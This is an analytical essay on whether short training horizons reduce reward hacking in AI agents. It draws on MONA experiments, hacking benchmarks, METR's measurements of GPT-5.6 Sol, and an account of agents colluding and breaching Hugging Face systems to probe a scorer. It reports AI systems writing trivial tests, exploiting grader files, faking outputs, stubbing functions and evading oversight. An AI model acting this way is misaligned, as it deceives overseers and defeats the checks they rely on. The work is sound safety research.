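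An environment where the order is reversed is easy to build. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes a 5 by 5 grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The agent can vacuum up a patch and carry it to the bin, one load at a time, or it can cover the patch with a rug. A sensor gives reward for every cell that doesn't look dirty, including covered ones.

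Under these rules, vacuuming the first patch and covering it earn the same reward at a horizon of 1. At longer horizons covering earns more, because the agent can go straight to the next patch without a trip to the bin. Emptying the vacuum never adds to the sensor's reward, so the agent does no better by using the bin at any horizon, and no horizon here keeps the task while excluding the hack. Such a horizon may exist in other kinds of environment, but we can't tell from Camera Dropbox which kind is more common.

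### Test-writing with a language model

The two language-model experiments that produced hacks are more realistic but less informative about the horizon. Both trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step episodes, so the only possible horizons were 1, which is MONA, and 2, which is ordinary RL.

One of them is the test-writing task from the opening example, where the model has to pass its own tests. A fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash scored the tests, under instructions to give each one 1 point if it was valid and correct, 0.3 if it was only one of these and 0 if it was neither. By these rules, ten copies of one easy test could earn full marks. The test score counted a tenth as much as the program score, which fell by 0.002 for every character of code.

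The team used 649 problems for training and kept 500 for evaluation, each with 10 to 20 independent tests to check whether a program worked. The model could already solve problems like these, so to leave room for improvement, the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions. They think this affected exploration in subtle ways. Without the instruction, ordinary RL still learned the hack, while MONA learned neither the hack nor anything else new.

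With ten random seeds per method, ordinary RL scored higher than MONA on its own training reward but lower on the independent tests. The transcripts show the hack developing. After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents wrote better programs, but the ordinary RL agent was already writing narrower tests. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letter of each word, its test inputs were single words or empty, while MONA's included whole sentences.

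By about 500 steps, the agent trained with ordinary RL was writing trivial tests. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Later it settled on repeating one test and returning a constant. The length penalty probably made this worse, since returning the list unchanged takes less code than sorting it. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. The researchers checked that both agents tried the multi-step hack during training, so the difference was in what training reinforced.

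In the interview, Filan raised a weakness in this result. As in the opening example, a scorer that rewarded only correctness would give a model trained with MONA no incentive to prefer thorough tests. Lindner agreed that the scorer probably had some bias towards more comprehensive tests, and said the team hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone. He expects that even then the model would have little incentive to drift towards trivial tests, since it doesn't start out writing them. He also thinks a scorer with a rough sense of quality is a fair stand-in for a human overseer. I think that's reasonable, but the good result then depends partly on the overseer's sense of quality and on the model's starting habits.

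### Loan decisions

In the other task, the model summarises a loan application, then accepts or rejects it based only on that summary. The researchers don't want the applicant's nationality to affect the decision, but they built the data so that using nationality would increase the reward. They first set the correct answer to "accept" whenever the applicant's income exceeded their expenses, then flipped 30% of the answers at random. Finally, they made every applicant whose answer was "accept" Welsh and every other applicant English.

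The reward is 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. An agent that decides by income and expenses is right 70% of the time and averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that decides by nationality can average 1. A separate copy of the model checked each summary for references to nationality and could subtract up to 1 from the reward for that step.

Over five seeds, MONA scored about 0.4, the most it could get without using nationality, and ordinary RL scored higher. The monitor gave almost no penalties to either. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary RL agent's score dropped sharply and MONA's stayed the same, so nationality was influencing the ordinary RL agent's decisions but not MONA's.

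In one run, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the results were much the same. This suggests that the difference depended on whether the reward for the decision counted towards the summary, and had little to do with the monitor. A further check with a frozen decision-maker indicated that ordinary RL first found a hack that needed little coordination between the steps, and later found one that needed more.

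MONA training never rewarded the model for writing a useful summary, yet the model's decisions were good. Lindner told Filan that this surprised the team. He explained that the applications are short, with perhaps five to ten relevant facts, and that nothing limited the summary's length, so the model could repeat most of the facts. He would expect some loss of performance with long applications and short summaries.

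In both experiments, a horizon of 1 kept the task and excluded the hack. A longer horizon wasn't needed for the task because the model could already do the first step well enough without credit from the second. The experiments don't show what happens on a task where good early steps are hard to find and hard to judge, which would need a middle horizon.

### An auction where the hack never settled

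Farquhar and colleagues also built a longer language-model environment, which gave inconclusive results. In it, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each agent had a private limit for every auction, and the winner earned the difference between its limit and the price. The researchers set the limits so that each agent had the higher one in exactly half of the auctions.

The researchers expected MONA, which learned from one auction at a time, to produce agents that start low and bid up to their limits, and it did. They expected ordinary RL, which learned from the whole series, to discover collusion, in which the agents let whoever had the higher limit win for a penny. The ordinary RL agents tried several forms of collusion, including telling each other their limits, dropping hints and signalling through the size of the opening bid. Their rewards spiked when they colluded,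 but they always went back to competing.

The researchers blame the training setup, which had to update several agents at once over much longer episodes. This was their only language-model experiment that allowed a middle horizon, such as two or three auctions, but no stable hack emerged for a shorter horizon to exclude. It also shows that agents trained with a long horizon don't necessarily settle on a hack, even when the hack earns more reward and they have tried it.

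### No horizon sweep with language-model agents

No published study seems to have varied the optimization horizon of a language-model agent over several values while measuring reward hacks. Lindner said the MONA team tested longer tasks in a gridworld because multi-step RL on language models was very hard to get working at the time. The language models often didn't try sensible strategies, so training had nothing good to reinforce. He expected multi-step RL to be much easier by 2025.

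The gap may exist partly because developers rarely change the discount factor. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all frameworks for training language models set it to 1, and few researchers explore other values. Many tasks also give a single reward at the end, so with a strict cut-off and no approval, their early steps would get no training signal.

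Studies that change the discount factor have mostly had other aims. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to shorten the answers of reasoning models. If each token (a word or piece of a word) counts as a step and the discount factor is 0.999, a correct answer receives about 14% of its full reward if it takes 2,000 tokens and about 37% if it takes 1,000. The study tested several discount factors and chose the one that gave the shortest answers while matching the undiscounted model's training accuracy. It reports accuracy and length but not hacking. A discount like this favours whatever finishes sooner, so it could also favour a shortcut hack.

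*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) comes a bit closer because it shows a drawback of short horizons. It gave each reward its own discount factor. A low factor worked well for a penalty on repetition, since the penalty then fell mainly on the words that had just repeated something. But when the factor for correctness was too low, performance fell, and the model became quick to abandon approaches that didn't seem to lead straight to an answer. The steps here are tokens within one answer, so the result may not carry over to an agent whose steps are whole actions. It does suggest that different rewards can need different horizons, which a single limit would not allow.

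*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) compares training on single replies with training on whole conversations, where the reward is the average score of the model's replies. Under both kinds of training, the reward kept rising while performance on a separate benchmark, MindEval, first improved and then declined. The model also used some of the same tricks in both, such as stacking several questions in one reply. A shorter horizon wouldn't have removed those tricks, because they raise the reward even within a single reply.

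## How long are the reward hacks that current models find?

Most of the reward hacks that researchers have measured take less effort than the honest work, often far less. The clearest exception is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, in which hundreds of AI agents spent days looking for a way to fool a scorer. Nobody seems to have compared several training horizons on language-model agents, so observed hacks are the best available evidence of how long real hack horizons are. This evidence is indirect, because almost all of the hacks turned up in tests of finished models, and a test doesn't show how many steps ahead rewards counted during training.

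### Actions in a hack and steps to its reward

A hack can take fewer actions than its hack horizon, as in the earlier case of Bob and the recommender. Suppose an agent copies a leaked answer at action 150 of a 250-action run, and a grader scores only the finished result. The copying takes one action, but the reward arrives 100 actions later, so training with a horizon of 50 would give no credit to the copying, or to honest work at action 150. If the agent can choose when to finish, it can copy the answer and submit immediately, and a horizon of 2 is then enough to give the copying credit.

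The number of actions a hack needs is a fair estimate of its hack horizon for most shortcut hacks, but it can be far too low for setup hacks. Benchmarks mostly record the number of actions, or how far through a run the hack happens.

### Hacks beside the honest solution

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 language models multi-step tasks and tools for running commands and editing files. One task is to find the entries in a 50 MB log that meet certain conditions, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 looked through the folder, found the grader's index, and copied the answers from it in two calls. Another task is to prepare data, train a classifier and evaluate it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checks submissions, saw that it never opens the trained classifier, and submitted invented accuracy figures with an empty file.

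Both are shortcut hacks, and so are most of the others. Across all models, 31% of the exploits bypassed required steps, for example by faking their output, and 24% took answers from files stored alongside the task. Tampering is harder to classify. In a task about speeding up a program, one model considered changing the number of iterations in the speed test because that was "simpler and more reliable" than rewriting the algorithm. For the choice of horizon, this behaves like a shortcut because it brings reward sooner than the honest work would, although it resembles a setup hack in changing the measurement first and collecting the reward later.

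Thaman also made the honest work harder without changing the opportunities to cheat. The median honest solution went from 12 tool calls to 23, and exploit rates rose for all 13 models, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. The smallest increases are not individually significant. Models apparently cheat more when the hack is shorter relative to the work. But the harder versions also had tighter limits and added decoys, so length may not fully explain the increase.

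In a second result, Thaman linked tasks into chains, and exploit rates stayed low for chains of one or two tasks but jumped at five. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth task being the first one graded on data the agent can't see, which leaves the agent unable to check its own work. The jump is therefore probably not evidence about horizons.

Thaman's tasks had a 15-minute limit. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 projects that would take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours, such as writing a C compiler. The median run had 2,347 steps. Agents attempted an exploit in 13.8% of the 1,300 runs and handed in work that contained one in 10.2%. GPT-5.5 handed in an exploit in 26% of its runs, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 0.5%.

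Several of these attempts took 30 to 40 steps or more, against 14 moves for the quickest hack in the earlier Camera Dropbox case. They used only 0.05 to 0.45 times as many tokens as honest runs. The token ratio probably exaggerates how short they were, because an agent rereads its earlier context at every call, which makes long runs use disproportionately many tokens. If the context grew steadily and nothing trimmed it, tokens would rise with the square of the number of steps, and the hacks would have taken about 0.22 to 0.67 times as many steps as honest runs. Even so, the hacks were shorter than the honest runs. A horizon of 25 steps might exclude a 40-step hack, but it would also cut off nearly all of a 2,000-step project that earns its only reward at the end.

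HackBench, a dataset from *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), contains 169 runs in which agents did machine-learning research. The median run had 264 commands, one of which was a hack. The researchers inserted the hacks in 128 of the runs, and the hacks in the other 41 arose naturally. The median is therefore limited evidence that hacks are short, since it partly reflects how people write them.

*BenchShield* (2026) recorded when hacks happen during a run. Of 456 runs, 314 contained reward hacking, and 80 of those contained more than one separate episode. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through the run and the median first success 76% of the way through, after the agent had done some legitimate work. In a run of 250 actions, those would be actions 150 and 190. The gap of 40 actions is only a rough indication of how long a hack takes, because the two medians come from separate distributions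 and the agent may have done other things in between. The exploits also formed chains, and a step that acted on the reward itself almost never came first, so many of these hacks probably needed some preparation.

Other hacks have no separate steps to count. An agent that builds a large program can make the visible tests pass and leave the rest half finished. *SpecBench* (2026) measured this as the difference between an agent's scores on visible and hidden tests. The difference grew with the size of the program and reached 100 percentage points among tasks of over 25,000 lines of code. Because the agent skips work, this hack is always shorter than doing the task honestly, and longer tasks have more work to skip.

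### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

Cheating on long tasks also disrupted an attempt to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. Task length is the time a person would need, not the time the model runs (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

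The estimate depends on what METR does with those runs. Take an invented task with ten runs, in which the model cheats seven times, solves the task honestly twice and honestly fails once:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Success rate on the invented task | Sol's time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 20% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 67% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
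| Count as successes | 90% | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR trusts |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks, which suggests that Sol cheated in every run on those tasks.

These figures show that the model cheats on tasks that take people a long time, and often enough to change the result completely. METR's post doesn't give the number of actions in each hack, and a task that takes a person 100 hours might be hacked in 5 actions or 500. The estimates also don't show whether the model cheated because the hack was shorter or because it couldn't do the work.

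In one of METR's two examples, Sol took a shortcut by extracting hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In the other, it put exploits into intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden test suite. If it used what it learned in a later submission, the hack took two steps, and the first was a small setup whose benefit came only later.

### The Hugging Face incident

The longest hack with a detailed public account happened in an evaluation. In early July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit weaknesses in software, on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but on 8 July some began exchanging messages. About 1,200 took part, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that gave them access to parts of the company's systems between 11 and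 13 July.

The two published accounts of the attack differ on the agents' motive. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI for six days and concluded, in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked, and that stealing answer keys mattered less. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 described the agents as cheating by looking for solutions online. On OpenAI's account, the attack would be a shortcut that took an extremely long time to reach, while on METR's it would be part of a setup hack, because information about the scorer earns nothing until an agent uses it to get a passing score. METR's account is more specific and draws on about 1,300 transcripts, though the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents that they call often unreliable.

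The agents also developed a much shorter hack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a post with the same title as the report that they had a cheat for every task within four hours. They didn't rely on it because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer, and they spent days looking for a way around that check. According to METR, OpenAI had not implemented the check, so the four-hour cheat could have worked. The longer effort did not produce a general way past the scorer in the period METR examined.

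The same tasks could be hacked in a few hours or over several days, and the agents pursued the longer hack because they expected stricter scoring. The length of the hack an agent pursues on a given task depends on which shorter hacks it believes will fail, so blocking short hacks can leave long ones as the best remaining option.

The hack is hard to compare with the honest work here, because many agents had tasks they could not complete honestly. In OpenAI's internal tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. If a task is impossible, no training horizon is long enough for the honest work but too short for the hack.

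Some agents also risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to gain information for the group. If training credits an agent only with its own rewards, even a very long horizon gives it no incentive to do that. The sacrifice was often small, because other agents recruited those that had little of their budget left or thought their own score was already lost. OpenAI thinks the agents first collaborated without permission because they generalized from training with an official collaboration tool, and that training then reinforced the habit. Limiting each agent's horizon might not have prevented it.

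The optimization horizon that produced this behaviour is unknown. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI describes the behaviour that earned reward but not the horizon used. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It gained access to the hidden original, copied it into its submission and received a positive reward. OpenAI found that cheating of this kind increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and that the vast majority consisted of finding answers on public websites or in old versions of a project. The rewarded cheating was mostly short, whereas the hack in the evaluation took days. Rewarding short hacks may therefore have been enough to produce a model that attempts long ones when it has time and nothing else works, but without knowing the horizon we can't rule out that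 training also rewarded longer hacks.

### What a shorter horizon does to shortcuts

As in the earlier example with three plans, shortening the horizon doesn't remove shortcuts. In Thaman's log task, if reward comes only with the finished answer, training needs a horizon of about 8 to credit the first honest step but only 2 to credit the first step of the hack. A horizon of 5 would therefore credit the hack's first step but not the honest solution's. With a horizon of 1 and an overseer's approval as the reward, whether training reinforces the hack depends on whether the overseer approves the call that copies the answers.

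Developers can reduce shortcuts by removing the opportunity for them or by judging single steps better. Thaman reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% by restricting which files the agent could reach, verifying each step, randomizing intermediate outputs and protecting the grader. Task success hardly changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after). In the software projects that Desai and colleagues tested, layered checks caught all 132 submitted exploits that the audit identified, so none earned a reward. Thaman expects such defences to become less effective as models find subtler exploits. Neither Thaman nor Desai and colleagues tested whether the defences still work when a model trains against them.

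An overseer that judges single steps also has to find the hack among many honest steps. If one command in a 264-command run is a hack, an overseer that wrongly flags 1% of honest commands will raise two or three false alarms for each real hack, even if it never misses one. Checking only the final result is easier but not enough, because agents in the BenchShield runs did legitimate work first and exploited the environment in the middle.

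### Are setup hacks rare, or just unrewarded and unseen?

Setup hacks may look rare in all this evidence only because developers have trained models on short episodes, or because nobody notices them. If so, we can't infer much from today's shortcuts about what training with long horizons would produce.

Some evidence supports the first half of that reply. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the unauthorized message exchange when they had more reasoning effort available. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) writes that several sources have seen exploits become more complex and require more steps. In one of his cases, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found and decoded the answers online. It succeeded in two runs and failed in sixteen. He also describes agents that look for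 another way to cheat when developers block the first, which fits what happened in July. But the survey collects cases and doesn't track length over time, so it can't show how fast hacks are lengthening.

Agents also still tend to choose shortcuts over setups in long runs when shortcuts are available. Agents in *SWE-Marathon* could take thousands of steps but mostly tried shortcuts that took less effort than the work. Rogero also cites an audit by Cursor, a maker of coding tools, of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max. An auditing model judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from retrieving a known fix. The number of setup hacks in current tests may therefore mostly reflect how many shortcuts the test designers left open.

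Most benchmarks also give agents little chance to benefit from setup hacks, because a run usually ends when the agent hands in its work and there is no later evaluation to prepare for. The agents at OpenAI avoided this limit because they could pass information to agents that were still running. Training on jobs with many scored stages would give a single agent a similar opportunity, but we can't tell from observations of single tasks how often the agent would take it.

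The second half of the reply, that setup hacks go unnoticed, is also partly right. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) detects only two hacks planted by researchers, reading a hidden solution and reading the tests, so its rates are lower bounds. Both hacks are shortcuts, and a benchmark built this way could never record a setup hack. Desai and colleagues also treat their rates as lower bounds, because their audit misses exploits that leave no trace. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed old runs and found ways its models had gamed their training tasks that it had not noticed before. Agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May.

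Hidden hacks can also be shortcuts. For example, an agent can fit its program to the visible tests without taking any action that looks suspicious. A setup hack takes more actions, which gives a monitor more chances to catch it, but its early actions may look like ordinary preparation. It isn't clear which effect is larger, so counting undetected hacks could either raise or lower the share that are setups.

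## Can long work be divided into pieces short enough to oversee?

A short training horizon reduces performance on a long project much less if someone can split the project into pieces no longer than the horizon and judge each piece when it is finished. Each piece can then be rewarded within the horizon, and the project's work horizon falls to roughly the length of its longest piece. The overall loss in performance from a short horizon therefore depends on how much long work can be split this way.

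In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Ought, the research organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit, proposed splitting long tasks into short ones that are "independently meaningful", an idea known as factored cognition. People would then give demonstrations and feedback for each short task. Ought called this splitting the fundamental problem to solve, so the post sets out a research programme and doesn't report a result. Ought also argued that people already work this way. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, even though they had no similar telescopes to go by.

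Ought's worked example is a literature review on whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The reviewer defines the question, searches for papers, and checks whether each one studied people similar to this person, is a randomized trial or an analysis of several, and has a low enough risk of bias. The reviewer then combines the papers that pass or, if none do, loosens the question and starts again. A supervisor could check any of these steps on the same day, without waiting to see how the person's health turns out. Ought concedes that the procedure is far from great.

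### What the claim needs

For the division to help, the supervisor has to be able to judge each piece mostly on its own. Someone also has to choose the pieces, and someone has to be able to check that choice. Ought says the system can do the splitting itself, since "task decomposition is another subtask, after all." That is true, but a plan is harder to judge than an item on it, because judging the plan means checking that its items add up to the whole job.

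The combined result can also be wrong when each piece is correct. Suppose the iron review judges every study correctly, but journals mostly published the trials in which supplements worked. The review's conclusion would be wrong, and checking the papers one at a time would not reveal the error.

Ought offers some evidence against its own position. Image recognition and language processing began with structured systems, but systems trained end to end replaced them, and nobody knew how to make the structured ones competitive on standard benchmarks. Ought expects similar pressure elsewhere. A developer starts with a sensible division but trains all the parts to raise one overall score, and soon no part can be understood on its own. One reader replied that anyone maintaining a divided system would face strong pressure to train it this way. These are mostly arguments about what developers will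 choose, and Ought thinks the pressure would weaken if divided systems got better.

### Who judges the pieces?

A year before Ought's post, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI tried something similar in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained GPT-3 to summarize small sections of a novel, then to summarize those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. Human labelers wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts. They could do this quickly without having read the whole book, because the model had already summarized the rest.

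So people judged the pieces, and the method produced sensible summaries of entire novels. But the summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books. Much of the gap is probably because GPT-3 is a weak model by current standards, and some may come from dividing the books. A labeler who sees only chapter 2 can't know that a locked drawer will matter in chapter 30, and a summary of chapter 2 can be good without mentioning the drawer. Still, a question-answering model using the summaries was competitive on a benchmark of questions about books and film scripts, so the summaries must have kept a fair amount of the plot.

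Results were better in mathematics. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process-based and Outcome-based Feedback*, the 2022 comparison described earlier, found that judging steps improved the reasoning but made hardly any difference to the final answers. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the error rate in the reasoning fell from 14.0% in the best earlier work to 3.4%. Reaching that rate required either feedback on steps or a reward model that imitated it.

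OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) compared two reward models, one trained on feedback on each step and the other on final answers alone. Another model wrote many solutions to each maths problem, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. The step-trained model more often picked solutions with correct final answers, and its lead widened as the number of solutions grew. This shows that judgments of single steps contain useful information. It doesn't show how well training with a short horizon works, because the reward models were choosing among finished solutions. OpenAI said it was unknown whether the result would hold outside mathematics.

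Mathematics looks well suited to oversight in short pieces, since a judge can usually decide whether a line follows from those above it without seeing what comes next. *PRO-Step* (2026) notes that research on step judges is still concentrated on formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is correct. When a model also looks things up, the judge has to check both the reasoning and whether the retrieved passages support it. Even within mathematics, trained step judges typically fail on problems harder than those in two standard sets, according to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025). *VeriGate* (2026) notes that a model trained directly on a step judge's scores can learn to exploit the judge's flaws. Reward hacking can therefore occur within a single piece, and dividing the work more finely doesn't necessarily prevent it.

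The source of the labels is a bigger problem for the claim that long work can be divided this way. Paying people to label each step is expensive, so developers often generate the labels automatically. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes having a model finish a partial solution many times and scoring the latest step by the share of attempts that reach the right answer. If 6 of 8 attempts succeed, the step scores 0.75. Each step gets its own score, but that score estimates a later result, which a short horizon with independent approval was meant to exclude.

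Judging an agent's steps by their later results may be hard to avoid. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) says that the correctness of a single action in agent settings is not clear-cut and has to be estimated from eventual outcomes. For example, whether an agent was right to open a particular file depends on what the file contained. The paper instead proposes using a program to check each component against a declaration of its inputs and outputs. These checks need no trained judge or step labels, but they can only test what someone has declared.

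In biology, a laboratory protocol can also be unsound even when each of its steps is sound, so checking only the steps could miss a flaw. *BioPRM* (2026) trains a model to judge every step of a protocol, and the same model separately judges the protocol as a whole.

### A million correct moves

Even with good judges, small errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about 0.004%. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed that dividing work into very small pieces can solve this problem on suitable tasks.

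The test used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, leading models mostly succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed completely with more.

The researchers gave each move to a fresh call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model. Each call saw only the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system kept asking until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability $p$, votes are independent and there is only one wrong answer to compete with, the chance of getting all $s$ moves right is

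$$P = \left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}$$

For the full 20-disk puzzle with $p = 0.99$, a lead of 2 votes gives practically no chance of a perfect run, a lead of 3 gives about 34%, and a lead of 4 gives about 99%. The model's actual error rate was lower, so a lead of 3 was enough, and the system finished the puzzle without an error, although one move took 18 rounds. The system also discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these tended to contain other mistakes and the mistakes tended to repeat.

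The method depends on the pieces being tiny, because votes count as agreeing only if they match exactly, and two long sequences of moves rarely do. At an error rate of 1% per move, the paper's cost formula implies that asking the model for 1,000 moves per call would cost more than ten thousand times as much as asking for one.

The system chose the answer to each piece by a vote among several attempts from the same model, not by the kind of judgment Ought had in mind. Voting removes random slips but keeps any mistake that the model makes more often than it gets the answer right. If a model chose a reward hack in most of its attempts, the vote would select the hack.

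Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy and fixed the size of a step in advance, to separate carrying out instructions from working out how to solve a problem. They describe the automatic discovery of good divisions as an open question. Their result is strong evidence that very long work can be reliable once someone has divided it well, but it doesn't show how often people can do that.

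### What the test suite did in the Bun port

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a real project with a similar structure. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs. In May 2026, he moved its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, using up to about 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude at a time. He estimates that the job would have taken three engineers about a year by hand. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so his account is not neutral, though he is open about what went wrong.

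Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and had the result written up as a guide. A second document listed how long each piece of data should stay in memory. After a trial on three files, the models translated all 1,448 files one by one. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation, two others, working separately from the writer, looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. In one example, a reviewer who saw only the changed code spotted that the program would release the same memory twice, a bug the compiler had accepted.

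So far this fits Ought's scheme well, since the pieces were small and two judges reviewed every line. But once all the files had been through review, Sumner writes, "Absolutely none of it worked yet." Some parts of the program had circular dependencies, which reviewing files one at a time had not resolved. Untangling these revealed about 16,000 compiler errors. After the models had fixed those, the program crashed as soon as it started.

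The final check was Bun's existing test suite, which makes over a million individual checks. The suite is written in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version as easily as the Zig one. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 within two days of the first full run on Bun's build servers. Sumner merged the new version only after the whole suite passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running.

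The test suite is an outcome measure, and the project depended heavily on it. Had Sumner relied on the reviewers alone, he would have accepted a program that didn't run. Once the program could run, each failing test became a short task of reading the error, proposing a fix and running the test again, with a quick result. Compiler errors had worked the same way. An outcome measure is compatible with a short horizon if the result comes within a few steps, and a detailed test suite can replace one distant result with thousands of near ones. The original translation of each file was different, because its writer would have had to wait days for a test result.

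The reviewers mattered where an outcome measure could be gamed. When Sumner asked for every part of the program to compile, some copies of Claude replaced the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, a shortcut hack that the compiler would have accepted. The models had also begun to write long comments justifying their workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The behaviour stopped within a few hours.

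Some faults got past both kinds of check. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed, and most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. In another case, a translated file contained a temporary value of 64 where the original used 2,048. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects hit the lower limit. A reviewer could in principle have caught this by comparing the one file with its original, so the fault was missed because of poor judging rather than because the work was divided.

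### Sound engineering, rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an AI agent on long work that has no test suite. They gave it the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personalities that language models can adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data has shifted away from what it was built for. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 in model credits and further credits for experiments to write a paper on each question. The original authors reviewed the results as conference submissions and, on a scale of 1 to 6, gave one a 2 and the other a 1.

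The agents handled the engineering without help. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The original authors were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

The problem was how the agents moved between hypotheses. Each tried its most ambitious idea first on a small or artificial dataset, dropped it when the result was disappointing, and moved on to something safer. Any one of these decisions might pass as ordinary scientific caution, but together they led both agents to the least interesting version of the project. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after 5 hours. Both finished with more than half of their model credits unspent.

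Part of this fault was visible in the pieces, though some of it appeared only in the whole. Testing an ambitious idea on a few hand-picked examples is a mistake in a single experiment, and a reviewer could object to it immediately. AI reviewers did object. The agents sent their drafts to a separate copy of the model and to outside reviewing tools, and the copy never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. Its final reviews contained many of the criticisms that the human experts later made, but mixed in with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although the criticism called for a new approach.

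The agents' judge found many of the right faults but didn't show which of them should have stopped the project. Kirgis and colleagues note that a reliable judge of research quality could drive quick progress through reinforcement learning. They can't tell whether theirs was reliable, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked equally accurate.

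The study also didn't try the arrangement that Ought proposed. No person reviewed the agents' decisions as they were made, and people intervened only to fix software, grant a 24-hour extension and ask for clearer writing. An expert reviewing the work at hour 5, when the first agent settled on its method, might have rejected that method. The experiment shows that agents could not run the whole project alone, but not whether the project would have gone well under close supervision or how much of the research the supervisor would have had to do.

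Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Members of the core team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they disclose this bias. Still, repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software led to similar failures. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, an older model in a comparable setup built and released an iPhone app, so task length in itself was not the obstacle.

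### More pieces than reviewers

Dividing work more finely makes each piece easier to judge but leaves more pieces to judge. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. By April 2026, AI tools were writing about 90% of new pull requests.

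The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The company relied increasingly on automated review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| a human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

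The typical reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. People still looked at most of the pieces, but less closely.

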